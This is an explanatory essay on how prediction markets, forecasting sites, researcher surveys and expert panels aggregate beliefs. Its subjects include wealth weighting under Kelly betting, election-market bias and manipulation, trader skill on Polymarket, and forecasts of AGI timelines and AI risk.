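Weighting beliefs by wealth improves a forecast if richer traders tend to know more, which can happen through repeated betting. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who follow the Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. If a trader believes the probability of "yes" is q and the price is π, the rule stakes (q − π)/(1 − π) of their wealth on "yes" when q is above π, and (π − q)/π on "no" when q is below π. This is the same as maximising logarithmic utility, so the price is again the wealth-weighted mean of traders' beliefs.

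Suppose Ann has $80 and believes an event has a 60% chance, while Ben has $20 and believes it has a 90% chance. The price is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.66.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth before | $80 | $20 |
| Belief | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Stake | $7.27 on "no" | $14.12 on "yes" |
| Contracts bought | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Wealth if the event happens | $72.7 | $27.3 |
| Wealth if it doesn't | $94.1 | $5.9 |

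If the event happens, each trader's new wealth is their old wealth multiplied by their belief and divided by the price. For Ann, that is 80 × 0.60/0.66, or 72.7. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the same numbers. An observer who was 80% confident that Ann's probability was correct, and 20% confident in Ben's, would be 72.7% and 27.3% confident after seeing the event happen. If Ann and Ben then bet on another event, each with the same belief as before, the price would rise from 0.66 to 0.68.

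Over a series of questions, these transfers limit how much worse the price can do than any one trader. Beygelzimer and colleagues score forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so lower is better. They prove that the price's total loss exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of all the wealth. This follows from the wealth formula, because a trader who beat the price by more than that in total would end up with over 100% of the money. For Ben, the limit is ln 5, or 1.61. That is a large gap on one question, but over a thousand questions it averages 0.0016 per question.

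The guarantee is relative to the best trader, who may still be wrong. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) simulates repeated bets on an event that happens 60% of the time, between one trader who always believes 30% and another who always believes 80%. Under the full Kelly rule, the second, more accurate trader eventually wins all the money. The price then settles at 0.80, because the first trader's low estimate no longer offsets the second's high one. The simple mean of the two beliefs, 0.55, would have been closer to the true 0.60. When both traders stake only a hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survive and the price averages 0.60.

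### What breaks the link between wealth and accuracy

The amount that people stake is thus evidence of their accuracy if they bet repeatedly and their stakes depend on past wins and losses. New money weakens this connection. Ben loses most of his influence if the event doesn't happen, but he can restore it by depositing part of his salary. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) shows, using 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, that traders systematically bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly resolve "no". Market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, gain from these losses. A closed group that kept making this mistake would eventually run out of money, so the losses could continue only with fresh deposits or new customers.

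Wealth seems to follow accuracy to some extent. In *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues examined 1.72 million accounts on Polymarket, a large exchange that uses cryptocurrency. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* (2026) reports that they identified 3.1% of the accounts as skilled traders, and that 44% of these remained skilled outside the original sample. Together with market makers, the skilled traders took over 30% of the profits. But a trader's overall income isn't always a sign of skill, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*.

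When a question is asked only once, traders' wealth has no chance to adjust to their accuracy. Ann may have $80 because she inherited it, and a single bet can't show whether she deserves four times Ben's weight. Traders can bring winnings from other questions, but those questions may require different knowledge. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) reports that sports betting makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and someone who got rich predicting basketball games may know little about elections.

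Stake caps stop successful traders from increasing their bets. PredictIt, a small political exchange, limited each trader to $850 per contract in 2016, and Crane and Strumpf argue that this kept profit-motivated traders from setting its prices. If a cap is so low that almost everyone stakes the maximum, a trader who is 71% sure bets as much as one who is certain. The price is then roughly the share of traders who put the event's probability above the price, as in Manski's model. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) makes the related point that a price is a weighted average of beliefs when only caution limits how much people trade, but may not be when their budgets limit them.

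Hedging moves the price even when everyone has the same belief. Suppose every trader has $100, believes that a tax cut has a 70% chance of passing, and will gain $50 outside the market if it does. They would like some protection in case it fails, so they want to buy "no". With logarithmic utility, mean belief m, wealth y and an outside gain of Δ, He and Treich's formula gives:

π = ym / (y + Δ(1 − m))

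Here the price is 70/115, or 0.61, nine points below the probability every trader assigns. Hedging has no effect in this model if traders' outside gains and losses average zero and are unrelated to their beliefs.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that if people share a belief and trade only for excitement, the price can still stay at that belief, because nobody wants to overpay. The price may be distorted when one side is more enjoyable to back, such as a popular baseball team, because too few people may be willing to take the other side for profit. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and notes that such distortions can persist if few informed traders bet against them.

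### Whether the price has to match the mean belief

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* calls Manski's paper "something of a red herring". It argues that supporters of prediction markets claimed that a price was a good predictor, perhaps the best available, and never that it was the traders' mean belief. It adds that Manski did not show that any other way of combining people's information predicts better. *Crowds Believe in You* cites a large forecasting tournament in which market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the forecasters' judgements, so the prices cannot always have matched that average.

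A price can predict well without being an average, as the objection says, but if the traders are correct on average, any gap between the price and their mean belief is a forecasting error. Suppose risk-neutral traders with equal budgets have beliefs spread evenly between 80% and 100%. The price equals the share of traders whose beliefs exceed it, so it is 83 cents, although the mean belief is 90%. If that mean is accurate, events priced at 83 cents will happen 90% of the time. This is the favourite-longshot bias, and Manski notes that Ali, an economist who studied racetrack betting, had used the same formula to explain it in 1977.

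A long record of prices and outcomes would expose such a bias, and forecasters could then correct for it without knowing what anyone believed. They can't do this for a new kind of question or a market with new rules, so they have to consider who is trading and why.

Some people also use prices to find out what traders believe. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) does this with contracts on economic statistics, and warns that their prices also reflect fees, attitudes to risk and out-of-date quotes. Manski's result is directly relevant to this use. If a contract on high inflation trades at 70 cents, the inflation figure published later will help show whether 70% was a good forecast, but not whether traders believed it.

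## Election markets whose traders do not resemble voters

In the two weeks before the 2012 US presidential election, a single account supplied a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney at Intrade, an Irish exchange. It lost $6.9 million. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, traced its trades in the exchange's records, which identify accounts only by number.

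On the afternoon of Election Day, the account was offering to sell tens of thousands of contracts on Barack Obama at 70 or 71 cents per dollar of payout, and to buy a similar number on Romney at 28 to 30 cents. An offer that large caps the price, because nobody needs to pay more than 71 cents until traders have bought all of it. Buying it all at 7:30 p.m. would have cost over $100,000, and traders had no way to send money to the exchange at short notice. Obama's price climbed on Betfair that evening but stayed near 70 cents on Intrade, where the trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold it there. At 9 p.m., just as the last swing state closed its polls, the trader stopped, and Obama's price quickly rose to match Betfair's.

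Rothschild and Sethi consider several motives for this trader. Someone exploiting the price difference between Intrade and Betfair would have bought Obama on Intrade, where he was cheaper, but this trader did the opposite. Hedging against the stock market is also unlikely, since share prices barely reacted when Obama did badly in the first debate. A sincere believer in Romney could have backed him more cheaply on Betfair, although Americans found that exchange harder to use. Rothschild and Sethi find it most plausible that the trader wanted Romney to look like a possible winner to donors, volunteers and voters, but they infer this from the trades and can't rule out sincere belief.

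In the autumn of 2024, a French trader reportedly bet more than $30 million on Donald Trump through several Polymarket accounts. Sethi suggested to the Wall Street Journal that someone was probably manipulating the price again, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive came out. The trader said he had no political aim and thought the polls understated Trump's support. Over the last month of the campaign, Trump's price on Polymarket averaged 59.5 cents. Crane and Strumpf put this at 2.4 points above Kalshi's price and one to two points above Betfair's and the bookmakers'. They do not estimate how much of the difference came from this trader.

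Each trader bet a fortune on one candidate, and nobody could have told their motives apart by looking only at the price. The first kept the price away from the eventual result, while the second moved it towards the result, if he moved it at all.

Critics in 2024 worried more broadly that the whole crowd of traders leaned towards Trump. The markets gave him a chance of winning 5 to 10 points higher than the leading poll-based models did, and several commentators attributed the gap to the traders, who were mostly young men and, on Polymarket, cryptocurrency users.

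### Who traded on Kalshi

Crane and Strumpf tested this criticism with anonymised records from Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, covering $338 million of purchases between 4 October and 5 November 2024. The critics were right that the traders did not resemble voters. About 86% were men, and they accounted for 97% of the money. Just over half of the traders were under 30, compared with a fifth of voting-age citizens.

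Men voted for Trump by 55% to 43%, so male traders who simply backed their own candidate might have pushed up his price. But Kalshi's traders tended to live in areas where Trump had less support. The average zip code gave him 49.3% of the two-party vote when weighted by residents, 44.8% when weighted by Kalshi's traders, and 27.7% when weighted by the money they traded. The selection gap when weighted by money was almost 22 points in favour of Kamala Harris, because the heaviest traders lived in places like New York and San Francisco.

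### Why a skewed crowd need not skew the price

Crane and Strumpf argue that a selection gap distorts a price only if traders' beliefs depend on the characteristic that makes them unusual. In the simplest version, trader i has a type vᵢ, such as the Republican share of the vote where they live, and a belief:

qᵢ = q* + ρ(vᵢ − v̄)

Here q* is the correct probability that Trump will win, v̄ is the average type among voters, and ρ measures how strongly beliefs follow type. If the price p is the average belief weighted by money, then:

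p − q* = ρ × Δ

Δ is the selection gap in type, also weighted by money. With a gap of −22 points and a ρ of 0.5, Trump's price would be 11 points too low. With a ρ of zero, it would be correct, even if every trader lived in Manhattan. (Their full model also allows for how sharply the chance of winning changes with the expected vote.)

They expect ρ to shrink as people trade more. A Harris supporter who expects Trump to win can make money by buying Trump, while one who buys Harris whatever the price will lose money on average and may stop trading. This is a version of the marginal-trader hypothesis, which holds that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price even if most participants are biased. Forsythe and colleagues proposed it in 1992 to explain the accuracy of the small Iowa Electronic Markets.

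To test it, Crane and Strumpf divided Kalshi's traders into five groups by number of trades.

| Trades | Share of traders | Share of volume | Return | Money on Trump rather than Harris | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% | 27% | 6.8 points |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% | 56% | 6.9 points |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% | 59% | 4.5 points |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% | 68% | −0.2 points, with the group below |
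| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% | 64% | −0.2 points, with the group above |

Return is profit after fees divided by volume traded. People who traded only once did worst. They bought at prices that implied a 44% chance of winning, but won only 27.5% of the time. Some may have bet on the candidate they supported, and others may have liked the bigger payout on the less likely candidate. Loyalty can't fully explain the losses, because single-trade users from Republican areas also mostly bet on Democrats.

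The partisan gap in the last column is the main test. Kalshi's records don't include traders' party, so Crane and Strumpf estimated it from the vote in each trader's zip code. A trader from an area that voted 80% for Trump counts as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. With traders weighted this way, the gap is the share of Republicans' money that went to Republican contracts minus the share of Democrats' money that did. It was about seven percentage points among people with up to ten trades and indistinguishable from zero among those with more than 100.

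Sex did not produce the expected bias either. Men put a smaller share of their money on Republicans than women did among people with ten or fewer trades, and there was no clear difference among more active traders.

### Weak points in the Kalshi evidence

Casual traders matter more than their share of volume suggests. People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of volume, but volume counts both purchases and sales, so someone who repeatedly buys and sells the same contracts adds to it each time without committing more money. Crane and Strumpf measure the direction of trades from purchases alone, and by that measure the same frequent traders supplied only 63% of the money in contracts tied to a party and 55% in the two main presidential contracts. The conclusion still holds, because the partisan gap across all traders, weighted by purchases, was only 0.6 points.

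Many of the heaviest traders were not expressing an opinion about the election. Market makers end up with contracts on both sides, so their holdings at any moment are more like inventory than a forecast. Crane and Strumpf therefore separated traders who had at least 10% of their money on each side from those who mostly backed one. Among people with more than 100 trades, the one-sided group had a partisan gap of 4.8 points and the two-sided group had none. In areas that voted more than 75% for one party, the gap among one-sided traders was 20 points.

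People who bet on a winner are therefore partisan even when they trade often. Frequent trading does go along with a shift towards profiting from price movements, and the traders who do this supplied about four-fifths of the heavy traders' money. Crane and Strumpf reasonably attribute this shift to the profit motive, but balanced holdings reveal little about what a market maker believes. The fair prices paid by the two-sided heavy traders are better evidence, as their contracts implied an average 51.4% chance of winning and won 50.7% of the time.

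Rothschild and Sethi found that 87% of traders on Intrade in 2012 never switched sides, and that people who bet mainly in one direction accounted for 69% of trading volume. Intrade's forecasts were still about as well calibrated as sophisticated averages of the polls. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Opposing biases may have partly cancelled out, so an accurate price doesn't by itself show that unbiased traders set it.

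Zip codes are also an imperfect guide to a trader's politics. A man in Brooklyn who makes thousands of election trades may not vote like his neighbours. Crane and Strumpf tested the zip-code method on PredictIt, where they knew the registered party of 46,739 accounts, and found that the local vote predicted the share of Republicans almost exactly. That supports the method for ordinary users, but the crucial group on Kalshi is the roughly 400 traders with over 5,000 trades each, which is a much smaller sample.

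The estimates are imprecise because so few people hold so much of the money. Among traders with more than 100 trades, a ten-point higher local Republican vote went with a 0.8-point higher share of money on Republicans (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.4 points). If beliefs followed location as closely as trades did, the central estimate implies that Trump's price was about 2 points too low, and the top of the interval implies that it was more than 5 points too low. The data thus rule out partisanship as strong as that of the casual traders, but not a moderate distortion in Harris's favour.

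Kalshi's price may also have originated on other exchanges or with bookmakers. It closely followed the prices at Polymarket, Betfair and the bookmakers, and a trader can keep prices on two exchanges in line without knowing anything about voters. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that records from one exchange can't show where the price originated. Kalshi supplied the data and has a commercial interest in the answer, so replicating the study with another exchange's records would be valuable.

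### Markets with capped stakes and named bettors

PredictIt's 2016 presidential market provides a partial replication, with some traders' actual party registration. If heavy, profit-seeking traders keep political bias out of the price, more bias should appear in PredictIt's prices, because its $850 cap limits how much those traders can stake.

Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, while registered Democrats put 36%. However, only 239 of the 962 traders were registered with a major party in the records. People who had donated to Hillary Clinton's campaign bought more Trump contracts than similar traders, which Crane and Strumpf interpret as insurance against her losing. A Trump contract cost 22 cents the day before he won, but one upset isn't enough to tell whether that price was wrong.

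In 2024, PredictIt gave Trump an average chance of 53% over the final month, while the markets without its cap on bets gave him 57% to 60% and the poll-based models gave him about even odds. This fits the theory, although PredictIt's high fees may also have played a part.

An older market had a very different crowd. New York newspapers used to print the names and stakes of people who bet on elections, and Crane and Strumpf matched 80 bettors from 1900 to that year's census. All were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, an occupation that employed 0.6% of the city's men. Their median age was 41, compared with 32 for the city's males aged 15 and over. (People without that kind of money made other bets. Newspapers reported losers having to push a peanut up a hill or wheel the winner down Broadway in a wheelbarrow.)

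The favorite in New York's betting markets won every presidential election but one between 1884 and 1940, a period that ended soon after scientific polling began. Prices can therefore be accurate even when the bettors are a narrow group. But the newspapers probably named the biggest and best-known bettors, and the census doesn't record how anyone voted, so the data on these 80 men can't show whether they bet according to their politics.

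### How accurate the prices were

Crane and Strumpf compare forecasts by their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average, over days and contests, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecaster, October–November 2024 | President | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
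|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (poll-based) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist (poll-based) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (poll-based) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

The first column covers only one outcome, so it is less decisive than it looks. Kalshi's average price for Trump was about 57 cents, and (1 − 0.57)² is 0.185. If Harris had won, the same forecast would have scored about 0.32, and a model that gave Trump a 51% chance would have scored 0.26. Every market would have scored worse than every model. The 30 days of prices make the comparison look larger than it is, because they all concern the same election.

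The seven battleground states add fewer than seven independent tests, since Trump won all of them and errors in state polls tend to go in the same direction. In the Senate, where Democrats won some of the close races, including Michigan and Wisconsin, Kalshi was only slightly more accurate than FiveThirtyEight. That is roughly what one would expect if part of the markets' advantage in 2024 came from being more optimistic about Republicans in a good Republican year.

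Kalshi's prices scored better than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts in only four of the 24 House districts. A trader who used FiveThirtyEight's probabilities to bet against Kalshi's prices would have earned 58 cents per dollar staked. The district markets opened six days before the election and attracted $236,000 in total, compared with $168 million for the two main presidential contracts. Crane and Strumpf see this result as support for their theory, because few people will research a congressional district when there is so little money to win. They concede that the sample is too small to separate the effect of thin trading from a single week's bad luck.

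The November 2026 midterms tested these markets again, in a good year for Democrats. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that traders bet more than $1.48 billion on the day's elections and correctly expected Democrats to take both chambers of Congress. They missed a Democratic victory in South Carolina. A source told Reuters that Polymarket's forecasts were about 98% accurate, but that figure is hard to interpret unless we know how many of the races were close. The result counts against a permanent Republican lean, since prices favoured the winners in both years.

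The markets did not repeat their clear win over the models. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found they did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign and pulled ahead only near Election Day, as the polls became stale. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that the forecasts of FiftyPlusOne, his own site, were better calibrated than Kalshi's and Polymarket's. He has an interest in that comparison, but the Times analysis also makes 2024 look like an unusually good year for the markets. The Wall Street Journal, excerpted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), noted that results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin had surprised traders earlier in 2026.

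*Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?* (Zitzewitz, 2026) covers returns from 1880 to 2025. According to Crane and Strumpf's summary, the study found no evidence that traders had overpaid for left-leaning or right-leaning candidates. It also found no overpricing linked to candidates' demographic characteristics in recent elections. Its long record avoids relying on one election, but it has no data on individual traders and so can't explain why prices were unbiased. A bias towards Republicans in some years and Democrats in others could also average out to zero over such a long period.

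### Skilled traders on Polymarket

If a small group keeps prices accurate, some accounts should win more consistently than luck would explain. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues looked for such accounts on Polymarket, in a study covering 98,906 events and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. Elections were only part of this trading. Crane estimates that Americans accounted for about 30% of Polymarket's volume in the year to April 2026, so most of the money probably came from people who can't vote in US elections.

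*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) uses a randomisation test to separate skill from luck. The test compares an account's actual profit with the profits it would have made from the same trades if it had picked its sides at random. The study classes the 54,477 accounts (3.14%) that beat at least 95% of their randomised results as "skilled winners". Another 29% made money without passing the test, and the study calls them lucky.

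The 3.14% could be due to chance alone, because a 5% threshold would let up to one account in twenty pass even if no trader knew anything. The evidence of skill is that 44% of the skilled accounts passed again on a separate set of events, which would rarely happen by luck. In comparable studies, only about 10% of skilled mutual-fund managers keep that status. However, the second set was a random selection of events rather than a later period, so someone who backed Trump across dozens of related markets in 2024 could look skilled in both sets because of one correct opinion.

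The researchers also found that skilled traders tend to react first to news and push prices in the right direction. But 69% of the winnings went to the lucky accounts, and ForkLog reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts counted as skilled. Some of the "lucky" accounts may belong to good forecasters who traded too rarely to prove it. Even so, accurate traders gain money much less reliably on Polymarket than in the models where winners gradually take over the market.

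Inside information is another possible source of accuracy. The researchers flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and became inactive afterward. Per dollar, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as skilled traders did, but according to crypto.news, they concentrated on too few events to explain the platform's overall accuracy.

An informed minority can improve a market's forecast only when someone has the information. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined 208 unscheduled geopolitical events on Polymarket, such as military strikes. One day before the first public report, prices pointed to the right outcome in only 56% of them, compared with all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. No group of accounts helped to predict whether an event would happen within days, beyond what the current price already implied. The paper also flagged 13.8%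 of the shares traded in the markets it studied as wash trades. In these trades, accounts trade back and forth without changing their positions, so a large volume doesn't always mean that people have committed much money.

### Betting on other people's goals

On Manifold, where people bet with play money, users often open markets about themselves, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. *Crowds Believe in You* compares 6,150 of these markets with markets on outside events. The personal goals came true 45.0% of the time, but the final prices averaged 49.4%, an overstatement of 4.4 points. For outside events, the overstatement was 0.9 points. Part of this 3.5-point difference arises because the two kinds of market ended at different prices. Between markets at the same price, the difference was 2.2 points.

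Almost all the markets opened at the default price of 50%. Traders then pushed the prices of outside events down towards the lower rate at which such events usually happen, but left the average price of personal goals almost unchanged. Within a day of trading, the prices of personal goals overstated their chances of success, even in markets where the person with the goal never traded. This did not happen when the question was about something the person would not want, such as falling ill.

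The formula ρ × Δ does not account for this error, because it covers only distortions caused by who trades. Here most of the traders seem to have made the same mistake, and replacing them with a representative sample might not have helped. Based on the laboratory research, one would have expected the opposite, since people are usually less optimistic about others' plans than about their own.

A well-informed minority did not correct the prices early either. Half of the markets had nine or fewer traders besides the creator, and traders could win only play money. People who had interacted with the creator before did no better than strangers. The creator knew the most, and their orders supplied 38% of the eventual movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for creators of markets on outside events, but most of this correction came late. Adjusting prices by the average error in earlier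 markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the prices' main fault was failing to distinguish the people who would succeed from those who would fail.

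## Combined forecasts of AI progress and risk

Forecasts about AI often concern events that may be decades away, whereas betting markets on an election are settled within months. One such event is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. People deciding how urgent it is to make such systems safe can draw on three main kinds of combined forecast: the forecasting website Metaculus; surveys of AI researchers, such as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*; and recruited panels, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events.

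| Who answered | When | Event | Year by which it is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | Someone announces the first general AI system | 2030 |
| Panel of superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel of experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
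| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Some disagreement is expected because the events differ, but the last two rows describe almost the same event, and their answers are 69 years apart.

### Metaculus

Anyone can sign up and forecast on Metaculus, according to its *Less Noise, More Truth*, so there is no response rate. Forecasters stake no money, but they receive scores when questions resolve. By the second half of 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of the first general AI system, and their combined median was 8 November 2030. A quarter of the probability fell before late March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036. A separate question about "weakly general" AI, which has less demanding criteria,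 had a median of 3 September 2027.

The published figure is a median that Metaculus weights by recency. Metaculus numbers the active forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. If all 1,900 forecasts were still active, the newest 190 would carry about 90% of the weight. Someone who updates every week would always have close to the maximum weight, compared with almost none for someone who forecast once in 2021.

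Forecasters here commit attention, rather than money as on Kalshi. Favouring new forecasts is reasonable because old ones leave out recent news. But people who keep returning to a question about AGI may also be unusually excited or worried about it, and the formula can't separate their fresher information from their stronger interest.

Metaculus has also published an aggregate called the "Metaculus Prediction", which it says gives more weight to people who forecast well in the past and then moves the result further from the middle to offset common biases. The benefit has been small. A comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that it had a Brier score of 0.122 across all questions, compared with 0.127 for the ordinary community prediction, although the difference can be larger for questions about AI.

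The medians have moved back and forth:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2023 figure comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the February figure from a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki. Earlier still, when 1,499 people had answered, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. The estimate for general AI therefore moved three years later and then almost all the way back.

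The latest shift in the median could have come from new forecasters alone, rather than from hundreds of people changing their minds. The number of forecasters grew by only about a hundred between February and the latest figure, but if those hundred had all forecast after everyone else, they would carry about 70% of the weight.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey starts from a defined population, so researchers can tell who did not answer. In an early survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). AI Impacts, a research group, has since run a larger survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

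For the 2023 survey, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the response rate at 15%, compared with 4% for another large survey of AI researchers. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The group sent about 2,000 participants $50 each to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

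The headline date gives every respondent equal weight, but it has to be calculated from their answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year can differ from the median researcher's date. If three people put the chance of an event by 2045 at 90%, 40% and 40%, the average is 57%, although two of the three think it will probably take longer. Adamczewski points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement (*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024).

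The wording of the questions matters more than who took part. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the questions, so differences between the answers can't be due to who took part. Some respondents named the years by which they thought machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their answers put the 50% chance 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers put it 34 years away. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two groups.

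In the same survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all jobs, or nearly all. The two dates were also more than sixty years apart in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible cause is that, before answering, people asked about occupations had to consider specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated.

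Critics have worried more about the 85% who did not respond. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If researchers with that view were twice as likely as others to respond, the true range would be 23% to 34%, which is much lower but still a substantial minority.

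AI Impacts has evidence against a bias that large. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and these people are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about AI. A median can hide differences, especially when people favour round numbers, but this result would be hard to explain if activists had dominated the sample.

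The known differences in participation bias the risk estimates in different directions. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who responded expected machines to outperform people sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population.

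Other surveys measure researchers' preferences. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. No event will reveal whether the researchers who ignored a survey about slowing down would have preferred to speed up, whereas the arrival of AGI will eventually reveal any error that a 15% response rate causes in forecasts of its date.

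### Recruited panels

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its forecasters and asks them repeatedly. Its 2022 tournament on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. In November 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for which it recruited 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The headline result is usually each group's median answer, so every panellist counts once.

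Forecasts can differ widely between groups even when the question wording is the same. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The groups also differed on AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, which 69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected to be positive.

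Whoever writes a survey's invitation list decides which experts it can include. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, for example, objected that "leaders" had left out several groups concerned about the same risks, including supporters of a pause in AI development. A higher response rate can't fix this, because the missing people were never invited.

LEAP's median expert date for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives this century, so quoting it alone leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. The panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held exactly these views would put the overall chance at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and at 50% only around 2057, when the conditional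 chance reaches 62.5%.

The panel's own vote also decides the answer, so panellists are forecasting opinions about AI rather than AI progress itself. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in its first results. Panellists had forecast how their colleagues would later judge the progress of AI, and the institute reported these figures as probabilities. A panellist can be certain that 30% of her colleagues will call progress rapid without thinking that rapid progress has a 30% chance. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. LEAP is also a three-year project, so somebody would have to reassemble a panel to settle a question that runs to 2100.

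### Why errors can last

On busy exchanges, frequent traders can profit by correcting a biased price, and over many bets, money tends to move towards people who have been right. AGI forecasts offer little opportunity for either. The question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), posted in January 2020, closes in 2200. It will resolve once, probably after the decisions that depend on it. Until then, a forecaster's track record can still count, but it has to come from other questions.

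Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey also give a forecaster who is sure that the crowd is wrong little way to act on her confidence. On Kalshi, she could buy thousands of contracts. On Metaculus, she has only one forecast, though she can keep it recent. In the survey, she has one response and is paid the same whatever she answers.

Scores are even less useful for the worst outcomes. Metaculus users put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. If they are right, low forecasts will earn good scores. If they are wrong, nobody will be left to lose points, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should give a low number whatever she believes. (The researchers' 5% isn't directly comparable, because it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and isn't limited to five years.)

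Forecasters also choose which questions to answer, so combining forecasts from different questions means combining the views of different groups. About 1,900 people have forecast the date of general AI on Metaculus, but only 357 have forecast how long superintelligence would take to follow weakly general AI, and 168 have answered the question on extinction.

Manifold's traders overestimated other people's chances of reaching their goals, so an open market and quick resolution don't guarantee that errors get corrected. But quick resolution at least lets people discover them.

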